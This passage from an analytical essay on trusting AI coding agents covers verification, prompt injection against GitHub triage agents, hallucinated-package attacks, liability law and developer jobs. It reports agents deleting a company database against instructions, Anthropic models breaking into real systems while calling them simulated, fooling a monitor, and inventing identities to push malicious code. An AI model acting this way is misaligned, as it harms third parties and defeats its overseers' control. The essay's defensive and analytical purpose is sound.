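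More verification can reduce how much people have to take on trust. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks, which was easier than producing the first proof because they had that proof to follow. But some boundary between what is proved and what is taken on trust always remains, and Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that a team should concentrate its ordinary tests and reviews there.

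Jones (2017), replying to Faria, argued that methods should be judged by which yields the most reliable software for the same resources, so comparing verified systems with unverified ones isn't enough. In 2017, the money for a proof could have paid for a lot of testing. At a dollar or two each, proofs now look far better by that measure, at least for small functions whose specification somebody has already checked.

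## Can the agent itself be trusted, apart from the code it hands over?

A proof covers the code that an agent hands over, but not what the agent did while writing it. To produce a ten-line patch, an agent may run two hundred commands on the firm's computers, install packages from the internet and read messages from strangers. The patch can be correct even if one of those commands leaked the customer list. Reviews, tests and proofs cover only the patch, so they would not detect the leak.

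### A clean program from a corrupted tool

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an early form of this problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which people hardly ever read. Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could put a secret entrance into a program whose source code was clean:

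1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and translated it so that it also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. A second addition recognised the compiler's own source. Whenever someone compiled a new version of the compiler, it put both additions back in.
3. After compiling and installing this altered compiler once, Thompson could delete both additions from the source. The installed compiler would keep passing them on.

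Thompson concluded that even careful reading of source code can't protect anyone from untrusted tools, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

A coding agent is less dangerous than that compiler in one way, because people can read the source code it produces. But it often works on the same machine that tests the program. If the agent has changed a tool there, even by accident, a passed test or an accepted proof is weaker evidence that the code is correct. A team can repeat the checks on a clean machine that the agent can't reach, as the server did for the CSV patch. This doesn't protect against harm outside the code, such as a leaked password.

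### Who relies on the agent, and how

V and colleagues extend Thompson's argument into a framework for deciding what evidence is needed to trust an agent. They distinguish three scenarios, in which a developer, another agent or an organisation relies on the agent, and four configurations of trust. Trust is "assistive" if a person stays in charge and "delegated" if the agent acts alone. "Process" trust concerns repeated rounds of writing, testing and revising, while "propagated" trust concerns results that outlast the exchange and others build on. The same piece of work can involve several of these at once.

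The framework then asks which of five properties matter most:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Functional adequacy | Does the output do what the task requires? |
| Contextual groundedness | Does it fit the actual project, including its rules and the packages it uses? |
| Verifiability | Can someone check the output and trace the decisions behind it? |
| Stability | Does the agent behave consistently in similar circumstances? |
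| Failure impact | How bad is a failure, and how easily can people detect and undo it? |

In their example, trust is assistive when a developer reads a patch and delegated when an agent commits the same patch unread. Failure impact and stability matter more in the delegated setting, but a team can learn little about either from the patch. To judge failure impact, the team needs a log of what the agent did unreviewed and a way to undo its changes. To judge stability, someone has to run the agent several times on the same task, because if it behaves differently each time, a careful check of one run is little help in predicting the next. SWE-bench's scores don't cover these repeated runs.

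V and colleagues suggest that an agent passing work to another agent attach a record of what it checked and what it couldn't check, such as the version of a package. This would help the next agent only if the record is complete, and the agent writing it is the same one that might have overlooked something.

The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. It also leaves out an agent's general conduct, on the grounds that conduct isn't part of any particular act of reliance. That seems a mistake for agents that can run commands, because they can harm people who never relied on them.

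### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can therefore try to give it orders, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, nearly anyone can file a bug report on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and many projects now use agents to sort these reports.

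The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes an attack on Cline, a coding tool. Someone reportedly used prompt injection against the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and eventually obtained credentials for publishing the software. In February 2026, they published an unauthorised version that installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a company's blog post, reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no sign of leaked user data. Reviewers had no patch to reject, because the agent's job was to sort reports.

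*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines how common such attempts are. The study searched 142.7 million reports, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. An agent that read a thousand random items a month would encounter one about every 275 years.

But attackers choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects belonging to six technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens. In one hidden note to a Microsoft project's sorting agent, the attacker claimed that the report had already passed review and ordered the agent to let it through. The search also left out attacks that weren't hidden, like the one on Cline, which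 was in the title of a bug report.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four models never obeyed, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed eight times (19%). A firm might well choose such a model to read every incoming report because it is cheap. The result for the other four is encouraging but not conclusive. A model that obeyed 7% of such attacks would have about a 4% chance of obeying none of the 43, and a determined attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases, which blocked the attacks but also left the reports unsorted.

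No model obeyed once the researchers removed the hidden comments. But projects also use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. This use made up about two thirds of the hidden text for AI that Nakibly and Babo found, and it grew fivefold, relative to the number of new items, between June and September 2026. Some of these notes record that a change has approval or may skip a check. Anyone who can comment could write the same note, and it isn't known whether the agents that read such notes check who wrote them. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, but a team that lets one agent act on another's approval should make sure that a stranger can't fake that approval.

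### Packages that nobody should install

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. LLMs sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, register malicious code under one of them and wait for someone to install it. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that if an agent installs it, the attacker's code may run wherever the agent is working.

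Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. All five models invented the same 104 names. These made up about 5% of the 2,282 invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented packages, so an attacker could reach many users by registering a few of them. Package registries block some of these names.

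Attackers don't seem to have made much use of the invented package names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and security researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

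Churilov tested models without tools, whereas an agent can look a package up before using it. This gives only limited protection. A lookup exposes a name that nobody has registered, but such a name is mostly a nuisance because the installation fails. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds. A firm is safer if its agents can install only packages from an approved list, although someone has to maintain the list.

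### A database deleted in nine seconds

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The founder, Jer Crane, says in TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage that held the data. Gizmochina adds that Crane was working in a test environment and that the agent used an access token it had found in a separate file. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that the company got its data back two days later.

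*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the data despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Instructions make such an action less likely but can't rule it out, and an engineer in a hurry could have made the same mistake. A token without permission to delete storage would have prevented the loss. The cloud provider could also have asked for confirmation, and backups kept elsewhere would have reduced the damage to a short interruption.

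Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write one from the record of the session, as anyone else could.

### Recklessness in pursuit of a task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but because of a faulty setup it did.

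In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI so that a user at the fictional company would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real firm's database.

In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic first took this largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but further experiments changed its view. When researchers showed separate copies of the model what its tools had returned, one piece at a time, the copies classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had classed about 1% that way in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way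 let it continue, and had been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish its task.

In another experiment, researchers replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. This is directly relevant to coding agents because they often receive their rules at the start of a session that lasts for hours.

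Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably far higher than in everyday use, because an automatic tester was trying to provoke the behaviour. The two newer models did harm only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated.

A second test gave models ordinary work, such as software engineering and running servers, that they couldn't finish without crossing the limits of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross them in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Recklessness evidently also occurs outside security exercises, and developers can reduce it. But progress isn't steady, since Mythos 5 did much worse in the first simulation than the older Opus 4.7, which caused severe harm in 22%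 of runs. Anthropic hasn't found a definite cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran separate tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer. A person rejected the code, so review can still stop an agent's misconduct when it takes the form of a patch.

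### Safeguards and their limits

The most dependable safeguard is probably to limit an agent's permissions to what its task requires. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read and label them, but it doesn't need a way to get the credentials for publishing software. It can't leak credentials it has no way to get, whatever it has read and however it reasons. Limiting permissions can't remove all the risk, because an agent that maintains the billing code has to be able to change it.

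Isolation means running the agent on a machine without access to customers' data or the open internet. It works only if someone sets it up correctly, and even then it may have flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Complete isolation also prevents an agent from downloading packages it needs, so firms are likely to allow some access.

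Filters check what an agent reads or what it is about to do. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that the action filter in its coding product would have interrupted two of them. It would have mostly missed the third, which looked like a normal exercise. A stricter filter would catch more but also block more legitimate work.

Logs let people reconstruct what happened and repair it, but only if someone checks them. Anthropic's first search of its records found three incidents, and a fourth, from January, was discovered only in August. Automatic monitors can check far more records than people can, but one of Anthropic's would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

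Several such safeguards together should catch more than any one alone, as with checks on code. In Anthropic's tests, the usual filters were off because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability, so little remained to stop the models once the isolation failed.

### How firms guard against their own staff

Firms have a similar problem with employees, who can make mistakes, fall for fraudulent emails or steal data. Besides trying to hire trustworthy people, many firms give new staff limited access, require a second person to approve large payments and keep backups that no single employee can delete. These precautions carry over well to agents. Security experts in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) similarly called for stronger operational controls after Anthropic's first report.

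Deterrents such as disgrace and prison can restrain a human programmer, but they can't be applied to an agent. The threat in Thompson's lecture was a programmer at a respected company, and Thompson wanted breaking into a computer to carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house.

Agents also act faster than employees, and copies of the same model are more alike than people are. A colleague might have time to stop an engineer who is about to delete a database, but nobody can step in when an agent does it in nine seconds. A message that tricks one copy of a model may also work on the same model at thousands of firms, whereas a fraudulent email that fools one engineer may not fool the next.

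A firm can, however, test an agent in ways that it could never test an engineer. Anthropic could replay the same moment repeatedly, changing a single sentence to see whether the model stopped. Before giving an agent access to its real systems, a firm could run similar tests on a copy of them, for example by leaving a fake access token in a file or an instruction in a bug report. But such tests cover only the situations that somebody has thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

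## Can AI replace engineers while a person must answer for the code?

An AI agent can't take the blame for its code, so a person or an organisation has to answer for any harm the code causes. Whether this keeps engineers employed depends on what "replace" means.

AI could write all the code while engineers still decide what to build and what to merge. It could release changes to users without any review. Or it could take over the whole job, including finding out what customers need, settling disagreements with colleagues and keeping the software running for years.

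### How far replacement has gone

AI has got furthest with writing the code. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three LLMs estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the median estimates for each contributor's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained at least 24 hours' worth of work, more than anyone could have done by hand. The share was about 0.9% in the second half of 2025, which is a better baseline than the 2.0% in the second quarter of that year because the earlier figure came from only two days out of 101.

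The trend in the estimates is more reliable than their exact values, because on a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates may also be too high if agents write more code than a person would for the same feature. All of the work counted was credited to people with permission to change the repository, so the analysis is evidence that engineers produce more with AI, but not that OpenAI could manage without them.

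Some code now ships without human review too. At the customer-support company that set out to double its output, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026, though some of those were probably trivial.

For the whole job, Aleti and colleagues set four conditions that an agent must meet to count as an engineer:

1. It handles work beyond coding, such as design, operations and requirements that keep changing.
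2. It plans and uses tools.
3. It works as part of a team, which includes taking feedback and negotiating.
4. It respects human values and constraints, justifies its decisions, and supports accountability and oversight.

Today's agents clearly plan and use tools, and they do some of the work beyond coding with uneven success. There is much less evidence on how well they negotiate. The models that broke into real systems during security tests did badly at respecting constraints. The fourth condition requires only that an agent support accountability, which it can do by keeping good records, but somebody else still has to be accountable.

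*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of whole jobs. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, the median of which had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

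Progress since then has been very fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* scored Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026, partly because of better software around the model. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for the company's newest model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Little of this work is software engineering. The index includes some web and game development, but much of the work is video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop and mobile apps, software testing and back-end development, partly because evaluators needed to judge each result on the spot in a web browser. They also left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client.

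So the 41.3% score doesn't measure how much of software engineering AI can do. AI may be able to do a larger share of small coding jobs, since agents could already build simple web visualisations in 2025 and failed mostly on things like animation. But an agent could score 100% without asking a client what they meant. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score wouldn't show how AI compares with people on the kinds of work they excluded. That work includes the teamwork that Aleti and colleagues consider essential to engineering.

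The evidence from late 2026 therefore supports replacing engineers with AI for writing code and for delivering some changes without review, but not yet for the whole job.

### Who signs for AI-written code

Contributors to the Linux kernel end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that the project adopted its first formal policy on AI in April 2026, after months of argument. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. If an AI assistant finds a bug, a person must send the report.

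The Linux kernel's rules on disclosing AI use didn't last. Its documentation first asked contributors to name the agent and model in an "Assisted-by" tag, and a later version shortened this to "LLM". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a recent kernel version carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the rule and others ignored it. By November the documentation had lost its section on the tag but kept the one on human responsibility.

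Torvalds, who created Linux, argued during this debate that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell later whether an LLM introduced a defect. That makes it harder to compare AI-written code with human-written code, but a tag that most people left off would have been a poor guide anyway. The post also quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made and suggest that contributors explain this in the accompanying message.

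Other projects have banned AI-written code. QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, did so in 2025, even though it uses the same certificate as the kernel. Its maintainers doubted that contributors could honestly certify their right to submit LLM output, because the copyright status of that output is unsettled. Gentoo, a version of Linux, had already banned AI-written contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. Bans are presumably about as hard to enforce as the kernel's tag was, since both depend on contributors being honest about their tools.

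"Full responsibility" in an open-source project is mostly a matter of reputation. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so if a volunteer's patch crashes a bank's servers, the volunteer normally owes the bank nothing. But maintainers may distrust the volunteer's next patch or ignore it. That risk gives people who hope to keep contributing a good reason to check an agent's work, but it has much less effect on someone who plans to contribute only one patch.

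Companies seldom publish their sign-off rules, though CodeRabbit's practice of sending risky changes to a responsible engineer is one example. Some companies must also follow industry rules. When firms that handle card payments review code by hand before release, the PCI DSS security standard requires a reviewer who knows secure coding and is not the author, and management must approve the change. These requirements are written as if a person wrote the code. If an engineer asks an agent for a patch and then reads it, the engineer could count as either the author or an independent reviewer. Treating the engineer as the author seems safer, because someone who wrote the request will tend to share its mistakes.

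### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will make software companies liable for certain kinds of harm even if no one was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

The directive counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Its introduction, which Lexaris reproduces, excludes "the mere source code of software" and classes software developers and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect.

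Only some kinds of damage count, which leaves out many of the failures that AI-written code is likely to cause:

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Faulty software overheats a heater and burns down a house | Yes, as damage to property |
| An update to a photo app destroys a family's pictures | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes a company's live database, as at PocketOS | No, because the data are for professional use |
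| Billing code charges customers late fees they don't owe | No, because they lose only money |
| An export leaks a firm's customer list | Usually not, unless a customer suffers a medically recognised injury |

Other laws may still help in the last three cases, such as contract law or the rules on data protection.

Where the directive does apply, using an agent doesn't excuse a firm from liability. A firm that sells software under its own name is liable as the manufacturer, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the firm owes the injured person. The firm can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale. As long as it controls the software, it also stays liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at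 the time. That defence would hardly cover a bug that an ordinary test would have found, even if no one at the firm had read the code.

Careful review isn't a defence either. If an engineer read every line and still missed the fault, the firm owes as much as if it had merged the patch unread. The directive gives firms a reason to prevent faults by whatever method works, and it doesn't require a person to read the code.

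Records now matter more because a court can order a firm to disclose evidence it holds, and will presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. The court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A firm can rebut these presumptions, but that will be hard if nobody knows why the agent wrote the code as it did.

Volunteers who develop free software outside any business are exempt from liability, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the result. A firm that ships the kernel in a device is therefore liable even for patches that volunteers signed.

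Each EU country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many are late. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated to August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having passed theirs. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament. Over the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no publicly known progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

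The EU also considered a separate AI liability directive, then withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents, including some during pre-release tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over them in October.

### Can a firm, an insurer or the model's maker answer instead?

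Firms already answer for most commercial software. When a faulty export loses a customer's data, the customer complains to the company without knowing which engineer wrote the code. In most countries software engineers need no licence, unlike the civil engineers who approve bridges, and courts rarely hold an individual programmer liable for an honest mistake. The law therefore mostly holds organisations, rather than individual people, responsible for code, and an organisation could remain responsible even if it employed no engineers.

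Answering for code involves not only paying for failures but also explaining what went wrong, fixing it and making sure it doesn't happen again. An agent with good records can do much of this. But unlike an agent, an engineer who will have to explain an outage to colleagues has a reason to check a patch carefully. A company's liability affects its employees only if managers make checking somebody's job. A firm without engineers would still need someone with the authority to stop a release and the knowledge to decide when to do it, and that person would be doing a good part of an engineer's job.

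An insurer can pay for damage and require safeguards before it covers a firm. But AI-written code may be hard to insure, because many firms use the same few models and one flaw could cause losses at many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays about €10 million a year on average, and more than €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the losses all come from one flaw in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, warns that firms' existing policies may not fully cover the new product liability, though brokers have an interest in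 selling new policies.

The model's maker could also be liable under the EU directive, as the manufacturer of a defective component, if the model runs inside a product, such as a chatbot in a banking app. The maker's liability is less clear if its agent only wrote some of the product's code, because the model itself isn't part of the product.

In the US, the draft SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Such a rule fits the case in which Claude Mythos 5 entered a real firm's database, since neither the victim nor any customer had asked for that. It fits less well when an engineer asks a model to add a late fee without mentioning working days and the firm then bills its customers wrongly, because most people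 would blame the firm before the model's maker.

One good reason to leave most of the liability with the firm that releases the code is that the firm knows whether a routine will sort holiday photos or control a heater, and the model's maker usually doesn't. If the maker had to pay for every failure, it would need to charge all users for the riskiest uses or forbid those uses. The argument is weaker for faults that the maker could have found but the firm couldn't have found by any reasonable check, such as the model's tendency to behave recklessly when that tendency shows up only in special tests.

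Contracts can also move losses onto customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. The EU directive wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### What a signature is worth

When an engineer signs off on code, people know who must answer for it, and the engineer has a reason to be careful. But the signature is evidence of the code's quality only if the engineer would refuse to sign some changes. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, eight of them faulty. If an overloaded engineer signs them all, 8% of the signed changes are faulty, the same share as before the review. If the engineer understands the code well enough to reject five of the faulty changes, and mistakenly rejects two good ones, then three of the 93 signed changes are faulty, or about 3%.

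When people approve changes faster than they can understand them, a rule of "full responsibility" may do little except determine who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person had little control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This is unfair to the engineer, and it also makes the firm less safe, because managers who blame the engineer may not ask why one person had 40 patches to sign that day.

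The person who signs for code doesn't necessarily have to understand every line. Under US law, the heads of listed companies personally certify their accounts without having checked each invoice, but they also certify that they have evaluated the controls meant to catch errors. An engineer could likewise sign for a process, stating for example that someone who knows the contracts has read the specification, that the tests ran on a clean machine and that a recent sample of similar changes had few faults. That signature would mean something because the engineer can know that those statements are true. But for faults the process wasn't designed to catch, it would be worth less than a signature from someone who understood the code.

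The kernel's policy does not allow this, since it makes the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. That is reasonable for software that so many people depend on. It also means the kernel can accept AI-written code only as fast as its contributors can review it.

### Are there already fewer jobs for developers?

Firms can cut engineering jobs even if no agent can do an engineer's whole job. Suppose ten engineers spend half their time writing code, and agents take over 80% of that work. The firm now needs only six engineers to produce the same output. But if cheaper software leads customers to want two thirds more of it, the firm still needs all ten. So requiring a person to answer for the code keeps some engineers employed, but doesn't determine how many.

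The best-known evidence of job losses comes from payroll records for millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers held steady or grew. Across all occupations, it found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs within the same firm and month.

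Comparing workers within a firm rules out some other explanations, such as rising interest rates making a company stop hiring young people of every kind. It can't rule out shocks that affected programmers in particular, and there were at least two. Technology firms had hired unusually many programmers during the pandemic. And from 2022, US tax law made firms deduct the cost of software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and co-authors left out computer occupations, so these shocks can't explain all of it, but they could still explain much of the fall among young developers. The timing supports this, since the fall began when AI could do only a small part of a junior developer's work.

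In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. They used CVs and job advertisements covering about 285,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment kept growing. But firms that advertise such jobs may differ from the rest in other ways. Some may have been moving money from junior staff to AI specialists before the tools had replaced anyone.

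In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect of large language models on either, and could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. This is strong evidence against large effects across these occupations up to 2024, but weaker evidence about young programmers, because a sharp fall in one small group's pay or hours would hardly change the average.

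The three studies are compatible if AI's early effect was mainly on the hiring of beginners. But their data end by mid-2025, so the studies mostly cover assistants that completed lines of code and answered questions, and can't show what happens to jobs when an agent finishes a day's work by itself.

If firms keep their senior engineers and stop hiring juniors, they may cause a problem that won't appear in employment figures for years. Engineers learn to judge code largely by writing it and having colleagues correct it. When the experienced engineers who answer for the agents' work retire, a firm may find that too few people understand the code well enough to take over that responsibility.

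## Should the standard for AI be the same as for people, or higher?

Whoever answers for AI-written code has to decide how reliable it must be. Roychoudhury and colleagues don't settle this, because trust "equal to or even greater" than people's could mean either the same standard or a higher one. There are at least two other answers. One is that the standard should depend on how much harm a failure would do. The other is that holding AI back does harm wherever it already makes fewer mistakes than people.

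### Judging the code and not its author

A customer wrongly charged a late fee loses the same money whether an engineer or an agent wrote the billing code, so it seems fair to expect the same of both. A stricter rule for AI can make software worse. Suppose 4% of engineers' changes are faulty and 3% of an agent's are. A firm that accepts 4% from its engineers but demands 1% from agents will keep giving the work to engineers, and will get a third more faults than if it had used the agent. A stricter rule also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, and the Linux kernel's developers found that this is easy to do.

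Nobody can directly observe how likely a patch is to be faulty. Reviewers have only the code and the test results to judge by, and both are weaker evidence when an agent wrote the code. A firm may therefore need more evidence to be as confident in an agent's patch as in a person's.

AI's shorter track record is a reason to ask for more evidence about its code, but not to demand fewer faults than we accept from people. A bank can require the same income from every borrower and still ask a stranger for more documents than a customer of twenty years. Much of the disagreement about standards for AI probably comes from confusing how much evidence to require with how many faults to allow. The best arguments for allowing fewer faults are based on how much code AI writes and how alike its mistakes are.

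### More code and more faults

At the customer-support company where pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, the fault rate per change would have had to fall to about 32% of its old value to keep the total number of faults constant. For example, if 5% of 1,000 monthly changes had been faulty before, the company would have had 50 faults a month. With 3,100 changes, it would stay at 50 only if the rate fell to 1.6%. An agent that made half as many mistakes per change as the engineers would still produce about 78 faults a month.

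The total number of faults may not need to stay constant. Three times as many changes may bring three times as many useful features, and users might accept a few more bugs for them. The total matters most when the resources for handling faults don't grow with the code, such as the number of engineers who can repair them at night. It also matters for security, because an attacker needs only one way in. For changes as minor as a button's colour, the old fault rate is probably good enough however many there are.

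### One fault at many firms

If a thousand firms each have their own engineer write a renewal function, some of the functions will crash on 31 January and others will fail in other ways, but if all the firms ask the same model, every function may crash on that date.

Models do seem to repeat the same security flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that many flaws recur in a particular model's code, even across unrelated kinds of application. An attacker who knew which model had written a website could use the site's visible features to guess where the hidden flaws were. Different models also share flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools and got largely the same vulnerabilities from each, with only three unique to one model. In *Cross-Cutting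 Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 65.5% of the requests had the same security outcome with all five models tested.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes, though. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 models. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry test and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

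Most of the shared failures came from one shortcut in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but three points almost in a line can fit inside a much smaller circle.

The experiment also allows a rare comparison between people and agents on the same task. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the average failure rate of the human programs at about 700 per million inputs. The agents' programs averaged 387, and 27 of the 48 never failed. The human programmers were students, and the task has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. Still, the result gives no reason to think agents are worse than people at this kind of problem.

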